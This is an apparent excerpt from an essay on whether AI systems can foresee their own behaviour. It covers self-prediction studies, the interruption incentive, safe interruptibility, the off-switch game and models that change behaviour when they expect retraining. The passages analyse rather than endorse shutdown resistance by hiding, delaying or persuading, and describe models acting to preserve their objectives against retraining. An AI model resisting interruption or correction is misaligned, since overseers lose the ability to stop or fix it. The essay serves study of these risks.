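Language models may be able to predict their own choices. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether they would continue a series of numbers with an even or an odd one. The models had to reply without any written reasoning. At first they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

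A model could get better at predicting its own behaviour by learning its habits from examples, as an outsider could. To test whether a model also draws on knowledge that an outsider lacks, the researchers trained Llama 70B to predict itself and trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, to predict Llama from the same facts. Llama's predictions were more accurate by 17 percentage points. In another test, the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training that didn't involve predictions, and its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour. This may be because the model internally works out the answer it would give and then checks the property it was asked about, such as whether the answer is even.

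However, the models did badly when the question depended on a long output such as a story, and the training did not make them better at related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

The comparison between models is also open to doubt. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because the two models differ, for instance in their training data. Similarly, a person can often guess a sibling's taste in food better than a stranger can, without any access to the sibling's mind. The same paper compared models' judgements about sentences with the probabilities models assign to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge how much randomness had gone into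 a sentence they had just written. It compared their judgements with those of other models that saw the same text, and found no real self-knowledge by this standard.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to their access to the concepts they have learned. It denies that the results show that models are at all aware of their own processing. It also cites a test in which models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would follow, and did only slightly better than chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence on models' access to their inner states as mixed.

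The foresight criterion depends on whether a system acts on its self-forecast, not on whether the forecast comes from introspection or from familiarity with similar systems. The person with the alarm clock would still meet it if they had learned about their habits from a flatmate. Binder and colleagues' models only reported their forecasts. A stronger test would be to let a model choose between doing a task itself and using a calculator, then alter its forecast of its own success and check whether the choice changes.

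### Expecting an interruption

An agent that can predict its own future may predict that someone will stop it. Suppose a task is worth 10 to an agent if it finishes and nothing if it doesn't, and there is a 0.3 chance that someone will interrupt it. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the agent can rule out interruption by giving up 1 unit of value, the expected value is 10 − 1 = 9. An agent that maximises expected value will do this, and would do so whenever it had to give up less than 3.

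An agent whose objective concerns only its task still has a reason to prevent interruption, because almost any task goes better if nobody stops the agent. It needs no fear of death or wish to survive. This is a problem with fixed objectives in general, since the people who interrupt the agent may have noticed that the objective is wrong, and the agent's calculation doesn't include their reasons. The problem arises only when the agent has a model that includes the interruption and a way to prevent it, and the heating controller in Indiana had neither.

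The designers could subtract points for preventing an interruption. A penalty of 5 would reduce the 9 to 4, which is less than 7, but they would have to define prevention broadly enough to include hiding, delaying and persuading. They could instead give the agent 10 points when someone interrupts it, so that it would gain nothing by resisting. But it would then have no reason to keep the switch working, and if the reward were slightly too high, it would try to get itself interrupted.

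Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed another approach in 2016, called safe interruptibility, for agents that learn from experience. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 6 for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains on half the days, and on those days a person stops the robot outside and brings it in before it gets any reward. Going out then yields an average reward of 5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

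Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to make the agent learn as if interruptions would not happen again. Some common methods already do this. Q-learning, for example, rates an action by the best the agent could do next, so it still rates going outside at 10. Sarsa, a related method, needs a small modification because it rates an action by what the agent actually does next, which includes the interruption.

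These results apply to learning under particular conditions, and the methods behind them keep interruptions out of the agent's calculations, which is a strange requirement for an agent with foresight. A robot that ignored a likely interruption might be holding a heavy box over someone's head when it was interrupted. A robot that had read about its off switch in a manual could plan around it without ever having experienced an interruption.

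### Uncertainty about the objective

In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, the robot has a reason to leave its switch alone. The robot does not know how much a proposed action is worth to the person it serves. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the action's value is *U* and the person always decides correctly, waiting has an expected value of

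E[max(*U*, 0)]

which is never less than the value of acting immediately, E[*U*], or of switching off, 0. The person's decision carries information that the robot lacks.

Suppose the action is worth 10 if the person wants it and −20 if they don't. The table shows the expected value of each choice. In the last column, the person wrongly blocks a good action or allows a bad one 20% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the person wants the action | Act immediately | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 20% of the time |
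|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

At 70% confidence the robot should wait even for the fallible judge, but at 95% it should not. A robot that keeps learning what people want may therefore stop deferring to them. This would do little harm if its confidence were justified. But if the designers left the person's real objective out of the possibilities the robot considers, it could become certain of the wrong one and act without waiting. The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to serve the person, and nobody knows how to guarantee that in a system trained on data.

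### Expecting retraining

Retraining can give an agent a similar reason to resist. If an agent cares about its present objective and predicts that training will replace that objective, it can expect its later self to do less to achieve it. If the training also depends on the agent's current behavior, the agent has a reason to behave in whatever way will preserve the objective.

Researchers have seen language models behave differently when the models expected retraining. The models may have foreseen a change and tried to avoid it, or they may have been repeating a pattern from their training data, which includes many stories and essays in which an AI resists its makers. A model that recognises such a situation might continue in the expected way, much as it completes a familiar proverb, without predicting what retraining would do to it.

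Researchers could help decide between these explanations by changing the forecast while keeping the situation familiar. They could tell the model that the retraining will happen as planned but will not affect the behaviour in question, or that nothing it does now will influence the result. A model that acts on a forecast should then have no reason to change its behaviour because of the retraining, whereas a model that is following a story might still change it, because the characters and setting are the same. The model's written reasoning would be useful evidence only if editing that reasoning changed what the model did.

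The two explanations can also both be true. Someone who knows about bank runs only from films is still acting on a forecast when they see a queue outside their bank and withdraw their savings. Similarly, an AI could get its beliefs about retraining from stories about AI and use them to predict what will happen to it. Its behaviour would then depend on a self-inclusive model and meet the foresight criterion, even if the stories were wrong. The AI might still have no lasting objective to protect, since it could be pursuing a goal it had taken on only for that conversation.
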